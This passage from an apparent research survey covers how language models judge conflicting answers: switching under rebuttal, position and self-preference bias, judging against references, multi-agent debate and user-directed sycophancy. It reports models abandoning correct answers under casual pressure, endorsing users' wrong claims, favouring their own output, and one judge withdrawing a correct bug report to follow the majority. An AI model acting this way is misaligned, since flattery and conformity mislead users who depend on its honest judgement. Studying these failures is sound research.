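| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7 | 35.5 | 89.1 | 71.3 |

On average, the models switched 56.1% of the time in conversation and 43.6% side by side. Seven of the eight models switched more often in conversation, although chance could explain the difference for DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o mini switched more often side by side.

When the models saw the two answers side by side instead of in a conversation, they gave up fewer right answers but also corrected fewer wrong ones. If half of a model's answers start out right, the average rates would leave it about 61% accurate after the conversation and 62% after the side-by-side comparison. So the presentation strongly affects how often a model switches answers but hardly affects its final accuracy. It still matters for interpreting a switch. For GPT-4.1, a switch multiplies the odds that the other answer is right by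 2.1 in conversation and by 3.0 side by side.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of the difference. The side-by-side prompt told the model to analyse both lines of reasoning before it answered, while the conversation prompt told it to reply with only a letter. A model that can work through the problem before answering may be more likely to keep its answer in either setting.

The researchers also varied the rebuttal. Three versions formally asked the model to assess the other answer, and three imitated casual remarks from a user. The last column, calculated from the averages, shows how much a switch multiplies the odds that the other answer is right.

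| How the other answer appeared | Switched, own answer right | Switched, own answer wrong | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 1.5 |
| Formal, half the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | 1.5 |
| Formal, answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | 1.9 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 1.5 |
| One casual sentence on where the arguments part | 38.1% | 58.8% | 1.5 |
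| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 1.2 |
| Side by side, full reasoning | 31.1% | 55.7% | 1.8 |

Every model switched answers more often when it was shown more reasoning, whether the reasoning was right or wrong. But the sentence "The answer should be C" caused more switches than the full argument did. It contains the same information as the formal answer-only version, which changed far fewer answers, so the models were responding to the phrasing. They may have taken the sentence as an instruction, or as a correction from someone who knew the answer. A model's concession after that sentence is therefore almost no evidence that the new answer is correct.

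The quality of the arguments mattered too. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored both arguments in 319 pairs on a 25-point scale. Where models had switched, the other argument scored 0.9 points higher on average, and where they had not, their own scored 2.6 points higher. (Gemini probably gave higher scores to arguments whose conclusions it shared, so its scores are not a pure measure of quality.)

All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and the questions were multiple-choice. Across all the rebuttals, models corrected wrong answers 27 points more often than they abandoned right ones on MMLU, but only 10 points more often on CommonsenseQA.

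### Preference for a position

Many judges favour the answer in a particular position, either first or second. To measure this bias, researchers show each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge will pick the first position half the time. Norman and colleagues found that on MT-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.4 percentage points away from half, Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.8, GPT-5.4 8.3 and Qwen 3 8B 19.2. GPT-5.4 therefore picked one position about 58% of the time.

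This average can hide instability, because a judge that favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on others may still average half. For a single comparison, a better guide is how often the verdict changes when the answers are swapped. For the typical judge among the 16 tested this way, it changed on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. GPT-4o mini's verdict changed on 38% of JudgeBench pairs. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that the bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, which is when a user most needs help.

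Asking the judge the same question again does not expose the bias. Qwen 3 8B, the most biased judge in the study, also gave the most consistent answers, with a test-retest score of 0.992 out of 1.

The direction of the bias depends on the task as well as the model, so a user can't correct for it by learning which position a model prefers. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 verdicts that changed when the order of the summaries was swapped. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these cases and whichever came first in only one. GPT-4o mini also mostly favoured the second position in that study, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

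### Preference for its own answer

In the side-by-side test in *Challenging the Evaluator*, the models picked their own answer 56% of the time, although that answer was right slightly less than half the time. They may have favored their own work, or they may have favored the response in a particular position, since the prompt presented a "first" and a "second" response and the paper does not mention swapping them.

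Self-preference is generally difficult to separate from quality, because a judge that often picks its own answer may simply have written the better one. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this by comparing the rank a judge gives its own medical answer with the ranks other judges give the same answer. Every judge, including a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements, ranked its own answer more favourably than the other judges did.

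Removing the models' names reduced the bias by only about 8%. The judges apparently preferred something in the content or style of their own answers, even without the names. This may be because a model tends to apply the same judgement of what matters when it grades as when it writes. If B left out a warning because it rated the warning unimportant, B would not mark its answer down for the omission.

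The preference seems to extend to related models, though the evidence is weaker. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly more lenient towards answers from their own families, after the researchers allowed for each judge's strictness and each model's quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found a similar family effect, but its calculation includes the judge's own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) avoids that overlap because no judge scores its own output.

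Not every model favors its own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Where models favored their own answers, the bias was about as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and GPT-4o's scores. A bias of that size can decide the verdict when two answers are close in quality, but it matters little when one is clearly better.

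### Preference for length or style

An answer's length seems to affect the verdict less than it used to. Norman and colleagues compared the verdicts on pairs of MT-Bench answers with the difference in length between the two answers. The correlation was at most about 0.01 for all 21 judges, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Research from 2023 had reported much larger effects. The new result comes from one prompt and one set of answers, and Norman and colleagues warn against applying it to other kinds of judging.

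An explanation that sounds reasonable still influences judges. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that judged answers to questions about images. When an answer came with a plausible explanation, the judges rejected wrong answers 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points less often and right answers about 11 points less often. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3%. The explanations made the judges more lenient without making them better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

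When a model compares two answers, that leniency could favour the one with more explanation. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that the mere presence of a long chain of reasoning misled judges, and that it made little difference whether the chain was the judge's own.

### Judging without being able to solve

A judge without a reference has to get its standard of correctness from somewhere. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, assume that it solves the problem itself and approves any answer that matches its own. If the judge solves a share $c$ of the problems, each problem has $k$ possible answers, and the judge's errors are spread evenly and unrelated to those of the model it judges, then its AUROC, where 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect, is

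$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + c - \frac{1-c}{k-1}\right)$$

The judge approves right answers at rate $c$, and approves a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. A judge that solves 75% of four-option questions would score 0.83, and one that solves 25%, the same rate as guessing, would score 0.5.

Shared errors lower the score, which is why checking A's answers against B's gave 0.70 rather than 0.83 in the 100-question example. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the other model often enough, its approval can be useless even when it solves many of the problems.

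The researchers tested the formula with a Claude Sonnet model judging answers by a Claude Haiku model:

| Questions | Sonnet solves | Highest score the formula allows | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, five options | 26.7% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Graduate science, four options | 62.6% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Factual questions, free text | 56.7% | 0.78 | 0.74 |

On research mathematics, Sonnet's verdicts were no better than guesses. DeepSeek-V4-flash showed the same pattern. It solved 73% of the science questions and scored 0.76 as a judge of them, but it solved only 8% of the mathematics and scored 0.31. (It ran out of room before answering 75% of the mathematics problems.)

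A judge can seem better than it is if it recognises hard questions and gives their answers low scores without examining them, because most answers to hard questions are wrong. When Chen and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same factual question, Sonnet's score fell from 0.86 to the 0.74 in the table. They could not make this comparison for the science questions, where a Haiku judge scored 0.79, above its supposed limit of 0.69.

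The formula also does not apply when checking an answer is easier than solving the problem. For example, a judge can reject an answer in the wrong units without solving the problem.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) offers more direct evidence that judges compare answers with their own. On one set of factual questions, a judge wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. The question contained no evidence about the answer, but it seems to have led the judge to settle on its own answer and reject others. When the judge had the relevant source text, it wrongly flagged 15%.

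Other judges mostly make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models graded solutions one at a time, and this accounted for 60% to 65% of the errors by the best three. Both patterns fit the idea that a judge compares each answer with its own. It would then reject a right answer when its own is wrong, and accept a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake as the other model.

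### What a reference answer changes

With a reference, the judge receives the question $q$, a correct answer $r$ and the candidate answer $c$, and *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes its verdict as

$$v = \text{LLM}(q, r, c)$$

As in the matching of free-text answers, the judge only has to decide whether $c$ agrees with $r$.

When a model judges an answer against a reference, its verdict depends on whether the reference is right. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models marked students' physics answers with no solution, with a correct one and with a deliberately false one. The correct solution brought their marks closer to those of human markers, while the false one made every model less accurate than having no solution. In some cases, models gave almost no marks to a correct answer because it differed from the false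 solution. A user who tells a model that a pasted answer is correct risks the same effect.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges that rely only on reference answers reject correct answers that the references leave out. Averaging several judges does not help, because they all use the same incomplete list. *Judging Against the Reference* examines another failure, in which a judge's own knowledge can override the reference answer it was told to use.

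### Approving one's own output

A model that chooses between two answers when it wrote one of them is also reviewing its own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether models approve their own output by asking a model to write something with a particular property, then asking the same model whether the result had that property. For example, a model had to change a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer the changed question. Ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, took twelve such tests covering 491 concepts.

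The scores correct for chance as kappa does, so a score of 0.78 on a yes-or-no test means the two steps agreed 89% of the time. Models usually accepted their own valid examples of a concept, with an average score of 0.89. When they had to write a correct answer with an incomplete justification and then assess it, the average was −0.08. Scores also varied within a single model, with GPT-5.2 scoring 0.86 on valid examples and 0.13 on "none of the above".

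Random variation explains little of this. When the researchers repeated 200 of the tests five times, an average of 92% of each test's results matched its most common result. Some of the high scores may reflect a tendency to answer yes, which the researchers could not fully separate from consistent use of a concept.

Models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after allowing for the models' accuracy on medical exam questions. The researchers estimated that a model with a self-agreement score of 0.8 instead of 0.5 would have 40% higher odds of repeating a mistake, which would raise a 30% rate to about 37%.

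The link between consistency and mistakes held only across models. Within a single model, the concepts it applied most consistently were not the ones it got wrong more often. With only ten models compared, some other difference between them could explain the link. Still, a model that reliably approves its own work will also approve its own errors, so B's approval of its own answer is little extra evidence that the answer is correct.

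### Nine disputes with an answer key

A panel of judges can also decide between a model's answer and a conflicting answer key, which may be wrong. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a system that certifies an answer or declines to. One model proposes an answer, another rewrites the argument as small steps with a justification for each, and model judges check every step. The system attempted 185 problems from a cleaned-up part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions by experts in many fields. It certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the key and nine did not.

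Four judges then voted twice on the nine disputes, once with the answers labelled only A and B, and once with labels showing which was Theoria's and which was the key's. The paper lists the judges as 5.5Pro, GPT-DR, Opus 4.8 max and Claude-DR, so they came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each could choose either answer or neither, and a verdict needed at least three votes for one side. In each cell below, the first number is from the anonymous round and the second is from the labelled one.

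| Problem | Votes for Theoria | Votes for the key | Votes for neither | Result over both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p392 | 4, then 4 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | Theoria |
| p560 | 4, then 3 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 1 | Theoria |
| p328 | 0, then 0 | 3, then 4 | 1, then 0 | Key |
| p367 | 3, then 1 | 0, then 2 | 1, then 1 | Ambiguous |
| p287 | 2, then 3 | 0, then 0 | 2, then 1 | Ambiguous |
| p143 | 1, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 3, then 2 | Ambiguous |
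| p205 | 2, then 2 | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | Ambiguous |
| p186 | 0, then 0 | 2, then 1 | 2, then 3 | Ambiguous |
| p460 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 4, then 4 | Ambiguous |

The panel reached the same verdict in both rounds on only three problems, two for Theoria and one for the key. Labels made little difference to the vote totals. Theoria's answers received 16 of the 36 anonymous votes and 15 of the labelled ones, while the key's answers received 7 and 9. But on p367, the panel reached a verdict for Theoria only when the judges didn't know which answer was the key's. Each judge voted once per round, so the label may have caused this change or it may have been random.

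The votes make it plausible that some of the nine mismatches are not errors by Theoria. Of the certified answers, 91.4% matched the key. The share counted as correct rises to 93.3% with the two cases the panel decided for Theoria, and to 99.0% with the six ambiguous cases as well. The paper also gives a "favourable" figure of 100%, which counts every certified answer that graders considered defensible. That figure must include p328, even though the panel sided with the key in both rounds.

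The panel may miss an error that its members share with the system. Claude Opus was one of Theoria's judges in at least one of the paper's tests. Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that judges trained on the same data may share blind spots, and that the favourable figure depends on the judgement of models.

The three-vote rule works well only if the judges make mistakes independently. Suppose Theoria is wrong and each judge independently has a 20% chance of siding with it. Three or more judges will then side with it less than 3% of the time. But if the judges tend to make the same mistake as Theoria, each might side with it 80% of the time, and the rule would accept the wrong answer in 82% of cases.

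In two of the disputes, p287 and p367, Theoria certified an answer that differed from the answer key. In a separate test, a Claude model and a GPT-based model each gave the proposed answers a single confidence score, and both scored these two answers high enough to certify them. Either the key is wrong or unclear, or all three methods made the same mistake, and further votes from Claude and GPT models would not show which.

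The choice of cases also favours the system. The panel examined only answers that differed from the key, so it could change a mark from wrong to right but never from right to wrong. Any of the 96 answers that matched the key still counts as correct, even if the key is wrong.

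## Does letting the models discuss settle the disagreement?

A user can also let several models respond to each other, which researchers call multi-agent debate. In the usual version, three or more models first answer a question independently. Each then receives the others' answers and reasons and gives an updated answer. After two or three such rounds, the most common answer becomes the final one. On the car-wash question, A and C might start with "walk" and B with "drive". A round later, all three might say "drive" because A and C changed their answers in response to B's point about the car, or "walk" because B switched to match the majority.

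An early study, *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du and colleagues, 2023), had copies of the same model debate and reported better reasoning and fewer false statements. But if a debate does better than a single model, that doesn't show that discussion helps, because a vote over several answers can raise accuracy without any discussion.

### Voting and talking

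*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the two effects by comparing debate with a plain majority vote over the models' first answers. Each group consisted of five copies of one small model. The nine kinds of debate tested differed in which answers each model saw and in the number of rounds (two, three or five). Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was as follows.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
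|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of the nine debates | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Qwen's result depends heavily on one benchmark. On simple arithmetic, the vote was right 99% of the time, compared with 76% for the best overall debate. On the other six benchmarks, the two were almost equal, at 73.2% and 73.4%. Llama's vote still led by about 2 points without arithmetic. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the vote and the best debate were within half a point of each other on both benchmarks tested.

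To explain this, Choi and colleagues describe each model by a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The chance that the model gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, and every answer it sees in the debate adds 1 to the weight of that answer. If a model has weight $a$ on the right answer and $b$ on all the wrong ones, and $c$ of the $n$ answers it sees are right, its chance of being right becomes

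$$p = \frac{a + c}{a + b + n}$$

Suppose $a$ is 7 and $b$ is 3, so the model is right 70% of the time, and it sees five answers from models like itself. If all five are right, its chance of being right rises to 80%. If only two are, it drops to 60%. On average 3.5 of the five are right, which leaves its chance at 10.5/15, or 70%. A single debate can raise or lower the model's chance of being right, but the average doesn't change, and mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

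Discussion can remove the benefit of voting even if no model becomes less accurate on average. If five independent models are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. If they talk until they all agree, and the agreed answer is right in 70% of cases, the group's accuracy falls to 70%. If they all adopt the answer that most of them gave first, the group stays at 84%, but a vote would have achieved that without discussion.

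The theory assumes that an answer has the same influence whether the reasons for it are good or bad. To see what a debate could gain if right answers had an advantage, the researchers let any model that reached the right answer keep it for the rest of the debate. Qwen's average rose to as much as 83.6%, but this method requires the answer key. When they used the majority's answer instead of the key, the best average was 76.3%, slightly below the plain vote.

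### Discussions that lower accuracy

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested mixed groups of models as well as groups of identical copies. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, let each group debate for two rounds, and compared its majority answer before and after the debate.

| Questions | Groups that lost accuracy | Groups that gained | Largest loss | Largest gain |
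|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 10 | 0 | 8.0 points | none |
| MMLU | 7 | 3 | 12.0 points | 5.6 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4 | 6 | 6.8 points | 4.4 points |

Differences of a point or two could be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, but the largest loss was much bigger. A group of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40% to 28% on MMLU, so the majority answer changed from right to wrong on at least 12 of every 100 questions. In the group with the largest gain, which had one model of each kind, it changed from wrong to right on at least 5.6 of every 100. That group ended at 63.4%, still 19 points below GPT-4o mini on its own.

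Individual models changed from right answers to wrong ones more often than from wrong to right. This is partly expected of a model that starts out mostly right, because it has more right answers to lose. But three copies of Mistral began with only 34% of the MMLU questions right and ended with 24%, so the starting point can't be the whole explanation.

Models were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model in the group shared it. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by telling the models that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise their payoff. The instruction did not noticeably reduce changes from right answers to wrong ones, and in many cases they became more frequent.

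### How a shared mistake gains weight

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, offer an explanation of why similar models converge on a majority view even when it is wrong. They treat a model as if it were choosing between underlying ideas, such as "the car has to come along" and "short trips are for walking", and writing its reply from one of them. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) gives their formula for the chance of a reply $z$ to question $x$, after the model has seen $n$ replies from the previous round:

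$$P(z \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto \sum_{\theta} P(z \mid \theta)\, P(x \mid \theta)\, P(\theta) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

Each idea $\theta$ starts with a weight based on the question, $P(x \mid \theta)P(\theta)$. For every reply the model has seen, the product at the end multiplies this weight by how likely that reply would be if the idea were right.

Suppose a model starts with 70% of its weight on the idea that the car has to come along, and the reply "walk" is four times as likely under the other idea. One such reply cuts the 70% to 37%, two cut it to 13% and three to 4%. That would be reasonable if the replies were independent, but copies of one model tend to share their mistakes, and the formula still counts the second and third "walk" as much as the first. When the replies differ, no single idea is boosted repeatedly, and a correct one has a better chance of prevailing.

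Estornell and Liu also concluded that mixing models of different abilities should improve debates, but Wynn and colleagues often found otherwise. For example, two Llama models joined by a Mistral model lost 6.8 to 8.2 points on each of the three sets of questions. Adding a different model helps little if it is weaker and the others sometimes follow it.

### Unanimity without new reasons

A discussion can also end a disagreement while leaving the group about as accurate as before. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, asked seven models from seven companies, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku, to judge whether pieces of code were correct. The models voted independently, then held three rounds of discussion in which each saw the others' verdicts and the first 400 characters of their reasons. The correct answers came from running the code on a full set of tests.

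On the 291 pieces of code with a readable verdict from every judge in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while the majority's accuracy went from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the discussion, the majority was wrong on 24 pieces, and checking only the split votes would have found 16 of these errors. After three rounds, it was wrong on 22, and checking the split votes would have found none of them because the judges were unanimous on all 22.

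To find out what caused the convergence, Shu repeated the first round of discussion, leaving out parts of it. The shares of unanimous verdicts below are calculated from the paper's figures for 280 pieces of code.

| What the judges received before the second vote | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| (First vote) | 43.2% |
| Only a request to look again | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
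| The others' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Most of the agreement came from asking the judges to look again, even though they had learned nothing new about each other. The others' reasons added only 4.3 points. In the full discussion, 96% of the judges who changed their verdict sided with most of the others. One judge correctly spotted a bug but then withdrew its objection, explaining that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

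Shu had to drop about half of the original 600 pieces of code, mostly because one model's replies were unreadable. The dropped pieces were the more disputed ones. The other six models converged in much the same way without that model. The judges could write only short replies, which may have left little room for a good argument.

Newer models don't always converge. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), groups that included versions of GPT-5.6 discussed 50 political and social questions. The models ended with the same option they started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons. But the tone they were told to use changed how much they said they agreed. At least 71% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker when the instructions called for a friendly tone, compared with at most 19% when they called for a hostile one. The questions were matters of opinion,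 so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 would keep a correct answer as often.

### When the user is wrong too

The models described so far disagreed only with each other. *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) added a user who always claimed that a wrong option was the answer to an MMLU question. Six open models, four from Qwen2.5 and two from Llama, had to say in one word whether the claim was correct. Over several rounds, they saw one another's latest verdicts, without reasons, and could change their own.

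The researchers also asked each model the question with no claim attached, and used three measures of sycophancy:

- the agreement rate, which here means the share of all questions on which a model endorses the user's wrong claim;
- stance-change sycophancy, which is the same share among only those questions on which the model's own answer differed from the user's;
- confident sycophancy, which is the average probability that the model gives to the word "correct" on those same questions.

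Suppose a model endorses 30 of 100 wrong claims. Its own answer had differed from the user's on 80 of the questions, including 16 where it endorsed the claim. Its agreement rate is 30%, and its stance-change sycophancy is 20% (16 of 80). If it gave "correct" a probability of 90% on those 16 and 40% on the other 64, its confident sycophancy is the average over the 80, which is 50%. This is higher than 20% because the model often came close to endorsing claims it didn't endorse.

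When the models discussed a claim without any further information, their accuracy fell from round to round. The claim was always wrong, so falling accuracy means that more models endorsed it. When a model changed its verdict, the researchers credited every model that had held the new verdict in the previous round. By that count, Llama 3B, one of the two smallest models, accounted for 23% to 27% of the changes in each of the other models, compared with an equal share of 20%. But because there were only two possible verdicts, several models get credit for the same change, even if none of them caused it.

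The researchers then gave each model a ranking of the others, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". The ranking that worked best came from testing each model alone on separate questions. It raised the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 points, and by 14 points on 15 subjects not used in the scoring. Llama 3B's own accuracy rose by 22 points. In a poster on the same work, Kasprova and colleagues report that sycophancy after the discussion fell by 8.8% for the group and 21.6% for Llama 3B.

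The gain may be partly due to the prompt's wording, which described a sycophantic model as more likely to "validate the user's incorrect stance" and so hinted that the user was wrong. Random rankings gave more mixed results, so the hint probably doesn't explain the whole gain. A more serious limit is that the user was never right, so the experiment can't show whether the rankings would also make models reject a true claim.

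### Where discussion has helped

Talking can improve on a vote only where the vote is wrong, and it must not spoil too many of the answers that the vote gets right. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, turn this into an equation, which in simpler notation is

$$\text{gain over the vote} = h\,r + m\,s - v\,d$$

On a share $h$ of the questions, the vote is wrong although at least one model had the right answer, and discussion corrects a share $r$ of these. On a share $m$, no model had the right answer at first, and the models reach it through discussion on a share $s$ of these. On a share $v$, the vote is right, and discussion makes the answer wrong on a share $d$ of these.

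For example, suppose the vote is right on 70 of 100 questions, and at least one model has the right answer on 15 of the other 30. If discussion corrects 40% of those 15 and 10% of the 15 that every model got wrong, but changes 5% of the 70 right answers to wrong ones, accuracy rises by 4 percentage points. If it changes 11% of the 70 to wrong answers instead, accuracy falls slightly, to 69.8%.

Zhao and colleagues found that discussion improved accuracy in groups of four small models based on Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. They had a model choose the final answer after a vote, both for the first answers and for the answers after each round. This step raised the accuracy of the first answers only from 76.1% to 76.5%. After two or three rounds of discussion, accuracy was between 78.3% and 78.5%, so the discussion itself added about 2 points.

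They also tested whether models respond to the quality of an argument or only to the answer it reaches. They took right and wrong arguments from earlier debates, removed every mention of the answers and matched the arguments in length. On both benchmarks tested, both models favoured the right answer more, on average, after the right arguments than after the wrong ones. Choi and colleagues' theory leaves out this kind of influence.

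*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that the average belief in the right answer can rise if models state their confidence, give more weight to others' confident answers, and are more confident when they are right. Chatbots that state high confidence in wrong answers wouldn't meet the last condition. Different first answers also help, because they make it more likely that at least one model starts out right. According to *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), training models for debate can make them favour correct answers when they assess each other's arguments.

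Models can also add more to a discussion when they have different information. Qian cites a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which two models argued before a judge model. Debate worked better than asking the judge directly when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, but results on other tasks were mixed. Assigning roles is a weaker way to create such differences. When Choi and colleagues told copies of Qwen2.5-7B to act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer, the best debate scored 84.2% on medical questions and the vote scored 82.4%. With similar roles on school mathematics, the vote scored 93.7% and debate scored 89.0%.

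Reasons that can be checked should help too, but the evidence is mixed. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, discussion made six of ten groups more accurate on school mathematics, but none more accurate on everyday knowledge. Zhao and colleagues tested four OLMo groups on a harder set of mathematics problems. On 3% to 6% of the questions, a group's first vote was wrong even though one of its members had the right answer, yet all four groups were less accurate after discussion than in their first vote.

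## How should a comparison be set up so that its result can be trusted?

The result of a useful comparison depends on the content of the answers, not on who wrote them, which came first or what the user seemed to want. The procedure below is for a user with two conflicting answers. Researchers have tested several of its steps separately, but apparently not the whole sequence.

1. Put the question to each model in about five fresh sessions, without mentioning the other model. A single reply may be a fluke, and the most common of five replies is a better guide to the model's usual answer. The sessions must be separate because a model that can see its earlier answer tends to stick to it.
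2. Remove the models' names from the answers, along with any sign of which answer the user prefers.
3. Choose an adjudicator, preferably one that wrote neither answer, and have it solve the problem before it sees the others' work. If its own answers vary from run to run, its verdict will be worth little.
4. In a new session, show it the two answers side by side, then repeat with the order reversed. If its reply depends on the order, discard it.
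5. Ask for the first step at which the solutions differ, not for a justification of either.
6. Settle that step by calculation, code, a proof checker or a source.

The models' names should be removed from the text, because telling a judge to ignore them may not work. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models cases in which one of the parties was the user, and told them to ignore that fact or to answer as if they didn't know it. Qwen2.5-7B still strongly favoured the user under every instruction. GPT-4.1 favoured the user slightly less under most of them, but favoured the other party when told not to be sycophantic. Even with the names removed, judges can still prefer answers written in their own style.

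The third step may lead the adjudicator to reject a correct answer because it differs from the adjudicator's own. The adjudicator should therefore solve the problem in a separate session, and the user should treat its solution as a third answer that could also be wrong.

### Four wordings of one request

Two models are asked for the final price when a shop raises a price of £80 by 25% and then cuts the new price by 20%. Model A combines the two percentages into a 5% rise, which is £4, and answers £84. Model B raises the price to £100, subtracts 20% of that and answers £80. A user could ask an adjudicator about these answers in at least four ways.

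| Request | What the reply will contain | What the user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "Explain why £84 is right." | An argument for £84, perhaps the same one A gave | Very little, since the request assumed the conclusion |
| "I think it's £84. Do you agree?" | A verdict that the user's opinion may have influenced | Ask again without the opinion |
| "Which is right, £84 or £80?" | A choice, even if both are wrong | Weigh it by how reliable the adjudicator is |
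| "Find the first step where these solutions differ, and say how to check it." | A takes the 20% from £80, and B takes it from £100 | Reread the question, which says "the new price" |

With the last wording, the user can confirm that B is right without trusting the adjudicator.

The evidence for these contrasts is uneven. Researchers have tested the effect of a user's stated opinion many times. The first wording asks for a rationalisation, and experiments have shown that rationalisations can persuade readers of wrong answers. Nobody seems to have compared the fourth wording directly with the other three.

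### Asking and asserting

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how much it matters whether a user asks or asserts. The researchers started with 40 yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten assertions, five affirming the claim and five denying it. Some were plain statements, and others expressed a belief or a conviction, held either by "I" or by "the user".

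GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to each of the 440 prompts ten times. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded every reply from 0 to 15 for sycophancy, which included flattery, excessive agreement and avoiding disagreement.

Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher, according to the paper. Among the assertions, plain statements produced the least sycophancy and convictions the most, and "I believe" produced more than "the user believes". Most scores were low, with a median of 1 and a maximum of 11, so the typical contrast was between almost no sycophancy and a little.

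The researchers also tried to reduce sycophancy in replies to assertions. The best method was to have one model rewrite the assertion as a question and another answer it. Compared with a control prompt that only repeated the assertion, this cut the odds of scoring above any given level of sycophancy by a factor of about 5.4, calculated from the paper's estimates. Having the same model do both steps cut the odds by a factor of about 2.6, and telling the model to reply "without being sycophantic" cut them by a factor of about 1.9.

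The study doesn't show that asking a question makes answers more accurate. The researchers deliberately chose debatable topics, and the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *Ask Don't Tell*, limits the findings to contexts that "lack a clear, factually correct answer" and leaves factual questions and longer conversations to future work. Two of the three models also graded their own replies, and none of the prompts contained another model's answer.

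Phrasing a request as a question can still bias the answer if the user has already revealed a preference. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and allowed only "Yes" or "No" answers. Saying "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by an average of 24 points compared with the question alone, and agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models.

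Sounding unsure didn't help either. The models agreed with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" about 27 points more often than with the same sentence ending in "right?". The difference in meaning may explain part of this gap, because a model could reasonably accept that either name might be better. The choices again had no correct answer. Given both studies, the safest way to set up a comparison is to leave out the user's opinion.

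### Finding the first wrong step

Researchers have tested models on finding the first mistake in a single solution, a task close to the fifth step of the procedure. *ProcessBench* (2024) gives a model a worked solution to a mathematics problem and asks for the earliest wrong step, if there is one. *FaithSieve* (2026) does the same for proofs. The model receives a problem and a proof with steps $s_1, \ldots, s_n$, and must answer either "correct" or the number $k$ of the first wrong step.

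*FaithSieve* reports two scores. Binary accuracy is how often the system correctly tells sound proofs from flawed ones. Exact accuracy also requires the right step number, so a user who wants a specific step to check needs this score. On 50 sound and 50 flawed proofs, a system that always answered "step 1" would have a binary accuracy of 50%, but its exact accuracy would be only the share of proofs that go wrong in step 1.

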